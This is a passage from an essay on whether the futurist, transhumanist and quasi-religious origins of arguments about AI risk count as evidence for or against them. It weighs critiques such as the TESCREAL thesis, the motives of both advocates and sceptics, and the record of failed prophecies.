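Advocates answered that the comparison with religion was wrong. A writer in the futurist magazine *H+* declared that the singularity "is NOT a Religion!", and Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agreed, although he thought it compatible with religious views. Hughes quoted a list of differences from Wikipedia that he presumed a singularitarian had written. The differences include an uncertain outcome that depends on human action, no special privileges for insiders and no punishment for unbelievers. These points fit some versions of the singularity much better than others. According to Maisonneuve (2010), Yudkowsky used to press Kurzweil on the uncertainty of the outcome, asking him from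 the audience at futurist meetings whether the singularity would be good.

| Feature of apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil | The Singularity Institute's warning |
|---|---|---|
| The body is a burden | Brains are slow and bodies die | Plays no part in the argument |
| The end is near | Within decades | No date |
| The end is certain | Technological evolution makes it inevitable | Depends on what people build |
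| Believers are saved | They live on as software | Everybody dies unless the machine has the right goals |
| A saviour comes | Superintelligent machines | Friendly AI |

The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil in every row, but it fits the institute only in the last. The Social Science Research Council describes the usual template of apocalyptic prediction as one in which a perfect new age follows the crisis and rewards the believers. The institute argues that disaster is the default outcome and that it would kill the people who saw it coming along with everyone else.

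Hughes's charge does fit the institute's remedy. A small group proposed to write the goals of a machine that would bring either extinction or an age without disease. That should make a reader doubt that the group could succeed, as Karnofsky did for other reasons, but it has no bearing on whether a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous.

### Other family trees

Later scholars proposed different ancestors. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) takes its title from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which predicted a singularity by 2021. Taillandier read mostly American sources from the 1960s onwards on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and found three separate ideas of what drives history: free individuals who use technology on themselves, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the rational adding up of everybody's interests over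 the long term. She interpreted all three as attempts to rethink liberalism after the Second World War. Another of her essays, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, covers visions ranging from utopia to the prevention of existential risk.

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ideals behind much AGI research have a more damning origin, the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. TESCREAL, an acronym they coined, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to humanity's spread through the universe), rationalism (here, the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people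 building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Their evidence is a history of ideas and the overlap in people and organisations among the seven movements. The careers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that the overlap is real. Transhumanism also has a direct link to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism". Hughes had already answered part of this charge in 2012, when he wrote that almost all transhumanists of his time insisted on reproductive freedom and considered breeding for better traits a foolish distraction. But a person can reject the eugenicists' methods, such as forced sterilisation, and still rank people by intelligence.

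In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, the futurist David Wood objected to labels of this kind because he thought they kept critics from understanding what they were criticising. But he conceded that transhumanism has a "shadow" of bad attitudes, which can deter outsiders from taking its central ideas seriously.

The bundle is a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous, partly because the people in it disagree about that. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to the same ideologies. If the same ideologies produced both opinions, we can't use their shared origin to judge which is right. The warning also has sources independent of the extropians. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance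 nearer. Turing also expected machines to take control.

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes AI safety as an epistemic community, whose members share convictions and ways of producing knowledge. It examines how the community grows through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. If the same community recruits people, funds their research and judges their prizes, agreement among a hundred members is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view separately. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related complaint that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

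In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, brought this kind of criticism to a wider audience. He combines the history of Silicon Valley's hopes with scientific objections to them, such as that Mars is a terrible place to live. Those objections are the stronger part of his case, because they hold whether or not the hopes came from science fiction.

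### Counting papers

Gebru and Torres had linked AI safety to eugenics, and Silva (2026) expected the field to leave out harm to Black people as a result. To test this in *Whose Safety?*, Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

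Silva set out in advance which results would count against the theory, but the classification partly guaranteed the result. The models had to put each paper into a single category. The definition of AI ethics included discrimination, while the definition of AI safety listed misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would usually count as ethics. A second result is less affected by this problem. Of 254 papers that focused on race, in any category, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. This is good evidence that researchers treat the two subjects separately, but an ordinary division of labour could produce the same separation without any influence from eugenics.

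Critics who focus on where an argument came from can also misread it. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and a "techno-utopian complex". Grba then argues against Bostrom that software has no reason to invent the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's argument depends on a machine's need for resources, not on a wish to dominate.

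### When is an origin evidence?

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false solely by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves. Yudkowsky changed his mind about superintelligence in 2002 because of a story he was trying to write. That is an odd reason to start thinking about a problem, but it doesn't show whether his conclusion was right. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, a reply to the psychologist, makes the same point about fear, arguing that emotions matter a great deal for persuading people to act but do not affect whether a risk is real.

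The origin of a belief can still be evidence about how far to trust the person who holds it. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain, and we learn that he decided by tossing a coin. He would have been equally likely to say "rain" on a dry day, so we should return to our earlier estimate of the chance of rain. Similarly, if futurists would have believed in superintelligence regardless of the evidence, their belief is not evidence for or against superintelligence.

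An argument's futurist origins matter most to readers who rely on the believer's word. Someone who has checked a premise for themselves has little reason to doubt it when they learn who first proposed it. But few people can check everything, and a person who badly wants a conclusion may offer good arguments for it and leave out good objections. A suspicious origin is therefore a reason to look for missing objections.

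### Did they want it to be true?

The wish to live forever is most relevant to the institute's second premise, that AI might improve itself into a superintelligence. Many futurists had longed for such a machine, and some hoped it would arrive in time to save them from dying. Their confidence that *k* stays at 1 or above in Good's argument should therefore count for less. A sensible outsider would give more weight to evidence from people without those hopes, or to measurements that anyone can repeat.

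The same wish cannot explain the third premise, that the machine's goals need not include human welfare. Someone who hopes a machine will grant eternal life has a strong motive to believe it will be kind. Yudkowsky held that belief until 2002, and when he gave it up, he also abandoned the plan on which he had founded the institute.

A critic could answer that fear is attractive too, because people who think they alone can prevent the end of the world get to feel very important. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, report Beth Singler's argument that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear. This may be true, but if hope, fear and anxiety can all produce the belief, the critic can explain away anyone who holds it, whether or not they have good reasons.

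Motives are more relevant to the institute's policy of trying to build safe AI instead of seeking a treaty to restrict it. People who want a technology may be too quick to decide that nobody can ban it, so an outsider should have asked arms control specialists for a second opinion. Yudkowsky has since changed his position, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would postpone what he used to hope for, so wishful thinking about the technology is a poor explanation of his present view.

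### A record of failed prophecies

The symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced grew out of a conference held in Bedford, England, on the lawns of the Panacea Society, a religious community. Its last member died in 2012, after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return. She believed that Bedford was the original site of the Garden of Eden and that she would live there with him forever. Prophecies of this kind have always failed, so it is reasonable to start with a low estimate for the next one. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) for the chance that the next prophecy succeeds after *n* failures and no successes. With 200 failed prophecies, a number chosen only for illustration, that is 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent.

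This record of failed prophecies is weaker evidence about extinction than about the return of Jesus. If a prophecy of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to count it, so any list we can make of such prophecies will contain only failures, however dangerous the world has been.

The choice of comparison is also disputable. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and raises the concern that religious stories may lead people to exaggerate the danger from AI. Climate scientists also warn of disaster, but few people would lower their estimate of global warming because the prophecies in the Book of Revelation haven't been fulfilled. Climate scientists have measurements and well-tested physics, while people who warn about AI have public arguments and a growing number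 of experiments, but no one has observed the event they fear most.

The institute's fifth premise, that correction may come too late, is the one most like a prophecy, because it describes a decisive moment after which nobody can change course. An outsider could therefore start from the low figure of 0.5 per cent and raise it if specific evidence supports the premise. If the evidence is 20 times as likely when the premise is true as when it is false, 0.5 per cent becomes about 9 per cent. The ratio of 20 is also invented, but it shows that a low starting probability is not enough to dismiss the premise.

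A 9 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence would easily justify paying some researchers to work on the problem, but not giving away one's savings because a forecaster has named a year. The record of futurists' own predictions is a better guide to how much weight such a date deserves than a comparison with the Book of Revelation. Good's guess of 1978 and Yudkowsky's of 2021 both failed, and Vinge's period runs until 2030. But people who dismissed the whole subject because of these failures also judged poorly, given how far AI has since advanced.

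### Whose future?

Origins are most useful as a guide to what people want. Bostrom's definition of "existential risk", for example, includes lost potential. Grba points out that a fair and sustainable society could therefore count as a catastrophe if it never made major technological progress. Someone who learned the term from a news story about killer robots would be unlikely to guess this, but it is less surprising given that Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association.

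The words "human welfare" also bring values into the third premise. Whether a machine's goals include somebody's welfare does not depend on who first raised the question. But anyone who tries to give a machine the right goals has to decide whose welfare counts and what to do when people disagree. Grba complains that AI developers tend to assume human interests fit together neatly. A reader who knows that the Friendly AI project began among a small group of mostly libertarian enthusiasts has a good reason to ask who would make these decisions.

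The largest policy question is whether to build AGI at all. A transhumanist who expects it to end ageing may accept a risk that seems foolish to someone who doesn't want a much longer life. Gebru and Torres reject the transhumanist's goals and recommend that researchers instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures. A person who accepted all five of the institute's premises could make the same recommendation, but would disagree with Gebru and Torres about why AGI is a bad idea, and probably about which harms deserve the most money in the meantime.

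Silva quotes Max Tegmark's remark that once people are extinct, all other issues "cease to even matter". The remark is true, but to divide a budget between discrimination that is already happening and an extinction that may never happen, people also need to estimate the probabilities and decide how much weight to give future generations.

### The sceptics' own reasons

If origins count against advocates, they count against sceptics too. AI researchers depend on public confidence in AI, and their field has suffered before when funders lost faith in it. Some of the experts Kruel approached would not speculate in public. The 2009 panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion therefore deserve less weight, for the same reason as Yudkowsky's confidence in one. The panel's idea of reassuring the public deserves even less, because researchers had an interest in avoiding the kind of moratorium that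 biologists had faced in the 1970s.

The people who study the movement's origins also have interests. According to Hughes, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association and push out the left, his own side. He had already called the institute messianic in 2008, but he repeated the charge after the defeat. Gebru founded her own institute, DAIR, whose page on the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, attacks large companies' spending on AGI. Researchers on AI's present harms compete with AI safety for attention and grants. None of this shows that Hughes or Gebru is wrong.

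Sceptics also have a record of failed predictions. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful atomic power as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Advocates can compare the AAAI panel to Rutherford. But experts have also dismissed many perpetual-motion machines and miracle cures, and few people remember those cases because the experts were right. The track records of both sceptics and advocates therefore depend on which predictions one counts.

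Advocates are not always careful about sceptics' motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort objections to the idea that AI is dangerous by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the objections are mistaken. They say at the start that they will reveal the critics' motivations, but later decide that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda. They also reject the suggestion that AI safety is a scheme to collect money. They argue that if safety turned out to be easy and every safety researcher lost their job, humanity would still be better off for having considered the problem. Even if that is true, it does not show that researchers' salaries have no effect on what they believe.

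The growth of the AI industry has made motives even harder to interpret. An AI company employee who says the technology could kill everyone may be advertising its power, and one who says it is safe may be protecting sales. Critics can explain either statement by the employee's salary, so they cannot use the salary to determine which statement is true. For that, they would have to examine how the systems behave and whether people can still correct them.
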